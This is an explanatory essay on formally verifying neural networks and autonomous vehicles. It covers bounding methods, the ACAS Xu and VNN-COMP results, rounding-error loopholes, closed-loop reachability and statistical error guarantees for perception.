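Omohundro also points out that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, and that every branch of engineering has tested models. This answers only part of the objection, because a car cannot locate ice on the road from the laws of friction alone.

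Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a doctoral researcher by 2026, which would make proofs much easier to produce. Antithesis reports that AI has since made formal verification of complex systems far more practical. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, and expected the difficulty to remain in the models and the data. Tolmach and Klaus likewise write that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. AI can now draft a model of a program from its source code, and the draft can then be corrected using tests. A city street has no source code, so Dickson's objection still applies to physical systems.

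Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but states that the agency has cancelled this part.

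In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple gave two reasons for the decision: AI was improving so quickly that many of the planned capabilities would probably arrive without the programme, and more likely than not, no applicant would have been chosen. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to ARIA, the programme now aims to build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and demonstrate them in cybersecurity. It was still running in September 2026, and ARIA's *Funded projects* listed its funding as open.

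Success in cybersecurity would not show that the approach works for a car or a drone, because cybersecurity is mostly about what happens inside computers, where models are easiest to check. ARIA did not say that it had found the physical world too hard to model.

### What tests have to check

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof still leaves its assumptions to be tested, but they can be easier to test than the car's safety as a whole, which the team would otherwise have to measure by driving the car and counting collisions. To support the claim about slippery roads with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs about 30,000 grip measurements without an exception, taken at random from the places and times where the car might have to brake hard. An ordinary car with the right instruments can collect these measurements, and they remain valid after a software update because a road's grip does not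 depend on the software.

Those measurements do not apply to a colder city or a different set of tyres. Slippery roads also come in spells, so 30,000 measurements from one summer would be very weak evidence about January. The measurements cover only one assumption, so the team has to check separately how quickly the brakes respond, how old the radar readings are and how often an obstacle moves towards the car.

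Teams can also use proofs to decide what to test. When the drone solver finds an arrangement of obstacles for which the mission's rules fail, a team can reproduce it in a simulator or on a test field. A failed proof often reveals an unwritten assumption, such as a limit on the speed of oncoming traffic.

Someone still has to choose which conditions to test. Researchers at the University of York start from a description of where a drone will work, derive a structured set of possible situations, and generate tests from it. The set is limited, but they can justify what is in it. Data from real drives are also incomplete. A parked lorry may hide a pedestrian from the sensors, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a pedestrian was there. TU Dortmund's *Till Schallau and Lukas Westhofen present paper at Formal Methods 2026* describes a method that estimates how many scenarios a set of tests has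 covered despite such gaps. Both methods begin with conditions that someone thought of, and any condition left out will be missing from both the tests and the proof. The vehicle therefore also needs time in ordinary operation, where unexpected things can happen.

People are the hardest part to model. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) combines proof and simulation in a case study of urban air transport. It proves that the requirements for the parts imply those for the whole system, and translates the decision-making software into a form that a model checker can analyse. Such a proof can show that the software always warns the pilot before it hands over control. If safety also requires the pilot to respond within five seconds, only trials with pilots can show whether they do.

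The table applies this division between proof and testing to the main types of test. Proof can replace the most testing in the top rows, where engineers wrote everything the test examines, and the least in the bottom rows.

| Type of test | What proof can do | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Replace most tests of functions that have contracts | Functions the tools cannot handle, and whether the contracts say what engineers intended |
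| Integration | Show that contracts fit together, and limit retesting after a change | Unproved interface code, timing, memory use and anything the contracts leave out |
| Hardware | Cover every reading and response that the hardware model allows | Whether real sensors, processors and brakes match the model, including when they are worn |
| Field | Cover all situations within stated ranges, and find difficult cases to try | Whether the surroundings stay within those ranges, and how well the vehicle interprets camera images, for which nobody has a full specification |
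| Operational | Show that mission rules hold in a limited set of situations | Whether the mission succeeds with real crews, maintenance, traffic or enemies |
| Human use | Show that warnings and handovers happen when the requirements call for them | Whether people notice them, understand them and respond in time |

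## Proving properties of neural networks

Engineers can prove narrow statements about a neural network, even though nobody can write down everything it should recognise in a camera image. A trained network is a fixed calculation. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*), which returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants, which engineers call parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate the output for one input, but it is difficult to prove a statement about all the inputs that nobody has tried.

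A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The statement to prove is:

*For every* x *in* X*,* f(x) *is in* Y*.*

The property to be proved is that every input in a set *X* produces an output in a set *Y*, so a single exception refutes it. For a traffic sign classifier, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness step in each colour value, and *Y* would contain the outputs in which "stop sign" gets the highest score. This property is called local robustness. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so *X* can contain 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers every image in *X* but no other photographs of stop signs.

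### Bounds, relaxation and branching

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how the main methods work:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for *x* from 0 to 1

The property to prove is that *y* is at least −0.1, which is true because *y* rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of the range and then stays there. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with 3,072 inputs.

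Interval analysis replaces each number with a range, as abstract interpretation tools do for program code. The first unit returns a value between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so it returns a value between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a *y* between −0.5 and 1. This range includes values below −0.1, so the attempt fails. In fact, *y* cannot be −0.5, because the first unit returns 0 only when *x* = 0 and the second returns 0.5 only when *x* = 1. The analysis includes −0.5 because the ranges do not record that both units depend on the same *x*.

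Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each unit's output between straight lines. Over this range, the second unit's output never exceeds the line that joins its two end values, so ReLU(*x* − 0.5) ≤ 0.5*x*. The first unit returns exactly *x*, because *x* is never negative. Therefore *y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* ≥ 0, which proves the property.

Branching lets the cruder interval method prove that *y* is at least 0. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit returns a value from 0 to 0.5 and the second returns 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 0.5. If *x* is between 0.5 and 1, the first unit returns 0.5 to 1 and the second 0 to 0.5, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover the whole range of *x*, and *y* is at least 0 in both.

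Relaxation sometimes needs branching too. The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) always returns its own input, but for *x* between −1 and 1 the best straight-line bounds guarantee only that the output is at least *x* − 0.5. To prove a lower bound of *x* − 0.1, a tool must split the range at 0. On each side, one unit returns 0 and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the calculation is exact.

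Leading tools combine these ideas in a procedure called branch-and-bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole of *X*. If they lie inside *Y*, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the problem in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

The tool can split either the range of an input or the behaviour of a unit, handling the case where the unit passes its input through separately from the case where it returns 0. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for 3,072 colour values gives more than 10⁹²⁴. Tools for image networks therefore usually split the behaviour of units.

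Each unit can double the number of cases, because both of its behaviours may be possible in every existing case. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases and 300 units about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these never arise in practice. Bounds often show that a unit behaves the same way throughout *X*, as the first unit does in the opening example, and the tool can drop any part of the problem it has already proved. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in every case.

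### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 networks with 300 units each, which came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the movements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

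Reluplex searches for a violation of the property and proves the property by showing that none can exist. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of these networks, so Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first does not require them to satisfy the ReLU function. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls lazy splitting. Many ReLUs never need to be split, which avoids much of the search.

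The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools. Of the ten properties to check, four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

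The tool SobolBox searches for failures by spreading sample inputs evenly over *X* and then moving the most promising ones towards a violation. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples. Search therefore catches most faults in a network with only five inputs, but it missed five of the faults here, and it cannot prove that the other 139 properties hold. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving that a series of turns keeps two aircraft apart also requires a model of the closed loop.

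### What the best tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run them on rented computers of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each wrong one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 competition had 24.

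The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It uses linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and it adjusts the slopes of the straight lines in the relaxation to get the tightest bounds. Nearly a third of the problems involve one set of very small sentence classifiers. It solved all of these and 91 per cent of the rest. The table gives its results for some of the sets most relevant to vehicles and robots.

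| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The estimate stays close to the intended distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
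| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives very small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

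The 94 per cent is not a measure of safety, because a problem can be solved by finding a counterexample. Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,182 were counterexamples. The winner solved 80 per cent of the traffic sign problems, in every case by finding a change to the image that altered the label, and nobody proved any traffic sign property. The traffic sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so this result may not apply to ordinary sign classifiers.

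The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 and left more than a third of the vision transformer problems undecided. If the permitted changes are small enough, most units in even a huge network behave the same way for every image in *X*, and the bounds stay tight. Transformers, the type of network behind most current AI models, also multiply values that depend on the input and apply functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

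The choice of problems also affects the scores. The vision transformer set excludes properties that a simple method can prove, so the tools look worse than they would on randomly chosen images. It also excludes most false properties. The tool Act reported proving all 200 properties, but a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score, and Act gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

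Even the tools with the best records have not been proved correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

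### How far this is from a vehicle

These proofs often cover inputs that are much closer together than those a moving vehicle would meet. In the set of indoor objects, one permitted movement of the camera is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds. The proofs are still valuable against an attacker who alters an image slightly, and they rule out one kind of erratic behaviour, but they do not show that the robot will recognise the same chair from the other side of the room.

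One way to cover more realistic changes is to describe them with another network. In the third row of the table, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool analyses the two together as one network with five inputs. This is close to proving that the estimated gap is right, which is what the braking example needs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which measure at most 64 by 64 pixels, and nobody has proved that these include what a real camera would record. The winner also found violations in 12 of the 21 cases.

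The networks that now control robots from camera images are much larger. Carmakers rarely publish the size of theirs, but some developers have released models openly. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm, has 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1, which developers are meant to shrink before putting it in a car, has 10 billion. OpenVLA is about 50 times the size of VGG-16. It is also about 100,000 times larger than the vision transformers on which the best tool failed in more than a third of cases, which is a more telling comparison because OpenVLA is built from transformers too.

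Camera images are also larger than those in the competition. Its simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition camera frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

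Verification is therefore practical today for networks that act on a few measurements, such as ACAS Xu. For a network that interprets street scenes, a much faster tool would still not solve the problem of choosing *X* and *Y*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists the specification of perception as an open problem and suggests that engineers may have to settle for statements that hold with some probability on data similar to the training data.

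### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to the example that increases the error, then trains on the changed version. This makes the network more robust, but it doesn't prove robustness because the search may miss the worst change.

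Instead of searching, certified training calculates bounds on the outputs that the network could produce for each example under all the permitted changes, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow. This favours networks for which simple bounds are accurate. The first two-unit example has a true range of 0 to 0.5, but interval analysis gives −0.5 to 1. The network *y* = 0.5 × ReLU(*x*) has the same true range, and interval analysis gives it exactly. Certified training would tend to produce the second network even if the first fitted the data better, which is why accuracy is lost.

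The 2026 competition included six image classifiers trained with a mix of the adversarial and certified methods. Their developers tried to verify each classifier on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A change of 2/255 means two brightness steps out of 255.

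| Images and permitted change | Correct on unchanged images | Correct, with a proof for all permitted changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Protection against changes of two brightness steps therefore lowers accuracy by at least 9.6 percentage points, and protection against eight steps lowers it by more than 37. Few developers would accept that in a car, where misreading an ordinary image is a greater danger than encountering a slightly altered one.

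The wider network is more accurate on unchanged images, but the tool proved fewer of its answers robust. It may well be the more robust network, because up to 74.6 per cent of its answers could be robust if the tool had time to finish, against 72.6 per cent for the narrower one. A developer who needs proofs would still have to choose the narrower network. Across all six networks, 2,994 attempts ran out of time, using nearly five weeks of computing.

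The method has improved, though. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained a small network with the adversarial method and verified it on 44.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for changes of 2/255. The best figure in the table for the same task is 66 per cent, partly because that network is larger.

Developers can also use verification during training by retraining the network on counterexamples. Suppose the first two-unit network must never return more than 0.4, but the tool finds that it returns 0.5 at *x* = 0.7. The developer adds this input to the training data with an acceptable output, retrains the network and repeats the check. Training might reduce the weight on both units from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the maximum to exactly 0.4. But it also lowers the output at *x* = 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.24, although the original output was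 acceptable. In a large network, such a repair can create a new violation elsewhere, so the cycle is not guaranteed to end.

Cersyve, one of the competition's problem sets, comes from a project that uses verification to guide training in this way. Its networks are safety certificates for simple control tasks, and each has two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters. The project supplies two versions of each network, one from before the final training and one from after. The best tools proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. This would be the expected result if the final training had repaired every network, but the published totals do not separate the two versions.

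### What happens to a proof after retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights. Suppose that retraining changes the first two-unit network to

*y* = *a* × ReLU(*x*) − *b* × ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

where *a* and *b* are positive. The earlier proof found that the second unit never exceeds 0.5*x*. This remains true because the unit itself has not changed, so only the last step has to be recalculated: *y* ≥ (*a* − 0.5*b*)*x*. With *a* and *b* both at 0.8, *y* is still never negative. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.2, the bound falls to −0.2 at *x* = 1, and the network really does return −0.2 there, which violates the requirement that *y* be at least −0.1.

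Retraining usually changes every layer, so few of the old bounds still hold exactly, but parts of a proof can be reused when the changes are small. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), Ugare, Singh and Misailovic identified regions in the middle layers of the original network from which the answer is always correct. They adapted these regions to the changed network and then only had to show that its inputs still lead into them. This made verification up to 4.1 times faster. IVAN, a later tool from the same group, reuses the record of which splits were useful. On average, it made verification 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times faster on image classifiers.

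These savings are useful, but they come from updates such as storing the same weights with fewer digits. A network retrained on a winter of new data may differ too much for the old proof to help. This hardly matters for small networks, because the competition's limits allow at most six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and a developer can run them again. Reuse would help most with large networks, but developers often can't get a first proof for those.

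The old network's margin can also help verify a new one. If the old network never returns less than 0 and the requirement is a minimum of −0.1, any new network whose output always stays within 0.1 of the old one's also meets the requirement. The tool then only has to prove that the two networks' outputs stay that close. The competition's standard format could not express a property involving two networks until a new version came out in 2026.

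A network that keeps learning in operation needs a new proof after every update. The vehicle could collect data while it drives and install new weights only after they pass verification, but it would then learn in steps rather than continuously. Farrell and colleagues recommend designs in which engineers can replace one part of the evidence without redoing the rest, which contracts already allow for the software around the network.

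### Rounding errors in verified networks

Most verification tools model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common single-precision format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A large network adds up millions of products, and different processors and program libraries add them in different orders. The same weights and image can therefore produce slightly different scores on two computers.

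Jia and Rinard showed that these differences can make a verified result false. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and used a tool meant to give either a proof or a counterexample. They took an image that the tool had verified as robust and darkened it until the tool could only just verify it. They then looked for the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong label, and added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range until rounding errors made the network give a wrong label.

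They tried this on 32 images from each collection with five ways of running the network, 320 cases in all, and in 82 of them found an image that the tool had ruled out. The attack worked in half the cases that used the fastest graphics-processor method, which also has the largest rounding errors. These figures measure what an attacker can achieve with carefully chosen images, not how often verified results are wrong, since most images are not so close to the boundary.

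A less exact tool, which used linear relaxation without branching, resisted this attack because its looser bounds happened to leave a margin. It verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard also defeated this tool, using a network designed to exploit its rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard propose that verification tools include the worst possible rounding error in their bounds, and that each proof come with a statement of which way of running the network it covers. They reject the more obvious remedy of proving slightly more than necessary, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because no fixed margin is safe for every network. For example, a final layer that multiplies the scores by ten million also multiplies the rounding errors.

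Some later tools do account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition now counts a counterexample against another tool's proof only if the input lies exactly within *X* and the network gives the wrong output on a reference computer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computer also rounds, so a borderline case might give a different result on another machine.

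Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even when a tool accounts for rounding and correctly bounds the exact result, the computer in the vehicle can produce a number outside those bounds because it adds in a different order. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly in a particular computing environment, and none of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for them. This matters most to a buyer who receives a network from a supplier it does not fully trust, as an army might. An honest developer is much less likely to meet the problem by chance, but should still treat the processor and program library as assumptions of the proof and recheck them when either changes.

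Verifying the network's code, with its actual number format and order of operations, would remove the gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers do not yet scale well to large networks. Changing the network may be more practical. If it uses only whole numbers, or fixed-point numbers with a set number of decimal places, engineers can limit or remove the rounding error, and the calculation they verify can be exactly the one the vehicle performs.

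## From a verified network to a safe vehicle

A network can satisfy every property that engineers prove about it and still steer a vehicle into a collision. One standard property for the ACAS Xu networks is that they advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Suppose a network advises turning left, right, right and left, for one second each, and then repeats the pattern. It always advises a turn, so it satisfies the property. But an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and turning at three degrees per second would stay within about 10 metres of its original line and still meet the intruder.

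Safety depends on the closed loop, which consists of the controller and the vehicle and surroundings it affects. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position, which then affects the next piece of advice.

### Reachability in a closed loop

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a vehicle could be in after each step. Its inputs are a set of starting states, the controller, and the dynamics, which are the equations for how the vehicle moves. The analysis finds every action the controller could take in the starting set, applies the dynamics to find all possible next states, and repeats the process from those states. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for every step calculated.

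Consider an aircraft taxiing along a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line. Each second, the controller estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and steers it back by half that distance. If the aircraft starts within a metre of the line and the estimates are perfect, it is within half a metre after one second and within 2 centimetres after six.

A simple tool might store only ranges. It starts with an offset between −1 and 1 metre and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. Adding the two ranges gives an offset between −1.5 and 1.5 metres, because the tool doesn't record that the correction always points back towards the line. The range grows by half at every step and reaches 11.4 metres either side of the line after six. The tool therefore cannot rule out that the aircraft has left the runway, although the aircraft is almost exactly on the line. The range is an over-approximation,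 which means it includes every state the aircraft can reach but also many it cannot.

As with interval analysis of a single network, splitting the range into smaller cells reduces the error. With cells 10 centimetres wide, the tool calculates an offset of at most 0.55 metres after one second, close to the true maximum of 0.5 metres. More advanced tools store each new state as a formula based on the starting state, plus a small range for the formula's error, so they can calculate that subtracting half the offset leaves half the offset.

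A controller that chooses between separate commands causes another kind of growth. If the network would advise left in some states of a set and right in others, the tool has to follow both branches. With five possible commands every second, there could in the worst case be almost 10 million branches after ten seconds.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided much of this growth by working backwards from collisions. They used the 45 prototype networks whose individual properties Reluplex had verified, and made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Their method has four steps:

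1. Divide all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 152 metres apart horizontally and at the same height, into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid, run the network at each point, and keep only the states where it gives the advice that leads to the near-collision.
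4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, which proves the group safe, or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, where the system is not yet active. The second result is a complete path from an ordinary encounter to a near-collision.

Rounding the inputs turns the network into a large lookup table, so the method only has to run the network, whatever its type or size. But a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the same way. When the method finds a path to a near-collision, Bak and Tran replay it with the original network, and use a finer grid if the near-collision doesn't recur.

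The method usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced near-collisions too. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder coming from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. When the advice switched, the intruder was directly behind the drone, where its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

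A proof that took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases did show that the rounded system is safe for drones flying at 305 to 366 metres per second. But those speeds are faster than an airliner cruises, and just below them, at 294 metres per second, the original system failed again. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 366 metres per second, close 732 metres in that time, so they could pass through the danger zone between checks.

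Simulation would also have shown that the prototype was unsafe. In 1.5 million random encounters at a constant shared height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions. Most involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, and none of the failures in 150 million such runs had a drone flying faster than 138 metres per second. The backward search found a failure with the drone flying at 269 metres per second. When the difference in height was changing, simulation found about one near-collision in 21 million runs. The formal method was therefore much better at finding rare failures.

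These results show that, for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, proofs about single pieces of advice were a poor guide to the safety of the whole system, even when nothing else could go wrong. They are not evidence that later versions are unsafe.

### What a perception network should be proved to do

ACAS Xu receives numbers such as distance and speed. A car or taxiing aircraft that uses a camera first has to extract such numbers from images. For the runway example, engineers would like to prove this property:

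*For every image the camera could take at a given offset, the network's estimate is within* b *metres of that offset.*

The controller would then err by at most half of *b* in each correction, and the aircraft would settle within *b* metres of the line. But nobody can define "every image the camera could take" in terms of pixels. The runway may be wet, a shadow may cross it, or rubber may cover part of the centre line.

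Pedestrians are even harder to specify, because they may use a wheelchair, carry an umbrella or stand half hidden behind a van. A rule that correctly separated images with a pedestrian from those without one would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers would not need the network. Proofs about images are therefore usually limited to local robustness around a labelled photograph.

Engineers can still calculate how accurate perception has to be. If the aircraft must settle within two metres of the line, *b* can be at most two metres. This gives the network's developers a clear contract to meet. But a network that reads real images will sometimes make larger errors, and Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such contracts give no measure of safety when that happens.

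### A generator in place of the camera

Engineers can instead define the set of images with a generator network, as in the competition's problems about the distance to a vehicle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The controller's network takes a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels as input.

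The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's offset, its heading, and two that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The researchers trained it on 10,000 flight simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They then joined it to the controller's network, divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, and used a verification tool to calculate the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell.

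The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from almost any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a narrow region around the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

The guarantee again depends on the quality of the generator. Another generator in the same study mostly produced images of the gaps between the dashes, so a proof using it could have been mathematically correct without covering what the controller does when it sees a dash. Katz and colleagues detected the problem by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make, and they used the better generator for the proof. But this check is itself a test on sample images. The samples also came from a simulator, so even a perfect generator would only have reproduced the simulator's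 runway, without the variations in weather and time of day that the researchers left for later work.

### TaxiNet and measured error rates

Another approach is to leave images out of the proof and measure how often the network is wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and sorted its estimates into five bands of position and three of heading. The table shows the results for heading.

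| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace the camera and the network in a model of the closed loop. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random according to the table, applies the controller's rules and moves the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. For 30 steps, this takes a fraction of a second regardless of the network's size.

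The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published rates and rules. An aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight ahead gets the correct command, to carry on, only 61 per cent of the time. It turns right in 27 per cent of cases and left in 12 per cent. After a right turn, the controller has a 3.7 per cent chance of ordering another, which is classed in the model as exceeding the 35-degree limit. The probability that the aircraft fails in this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent.

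That multiplication assumes that the two mistakes are independent. But consecutive images are usually similar, so a skid mark that causes one mistake may well cause another a moment later. If the same mark always caused both mistakes, the probability would be 27 per cent. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and could correct it with a larger table.

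The proof therefore shows only that, if the network makes errors at these rates in operation, the aircraft fails with the calculated probability. Only tests can supply the rates, so the amount of testing limits what can be proved. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images. By the formula for failure-free tests, this supports only the claim that it makes this error less than 0.14 per cent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to include the uncertainty about the rates throughout the calculation, but their tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

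The images must also represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network judged the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the risk of the aircraft straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps. The table gives the highest risk for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight.

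| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images combined | All images combined | 30.7% |

Every row uses the same network, controller and mathematics. An operator who relied on the combined figure would overestimate the risk at noon by a factor of ten and greatly underestimate it at dusk. Separate error rates are a clear improvement, and Watson and colleagues show how to limit the risk when the conditions change in an unknown order. But an expert still has to list the conditions and collect images for each.

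### Statistical guarantees and changing conditions

Conformal prediction uses a set of test runs to set a limit on the next run's error, without any assumption about how the network works. Suppose a team makes 99 test runs in the taxiing aircraft, notes the largest estimation error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 95th is 0.4 metres. If the next run is made under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no greater than 0.4 metres.

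Reachability analysis can use that limit as *b*. An aircraft that starts within a metre of the line is within 0.7 metres after one second and 0.55 after two, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 0.4. The team can conclude, with 95 per cent probability, that the aircraft stays within a metre of the line for the whole run.

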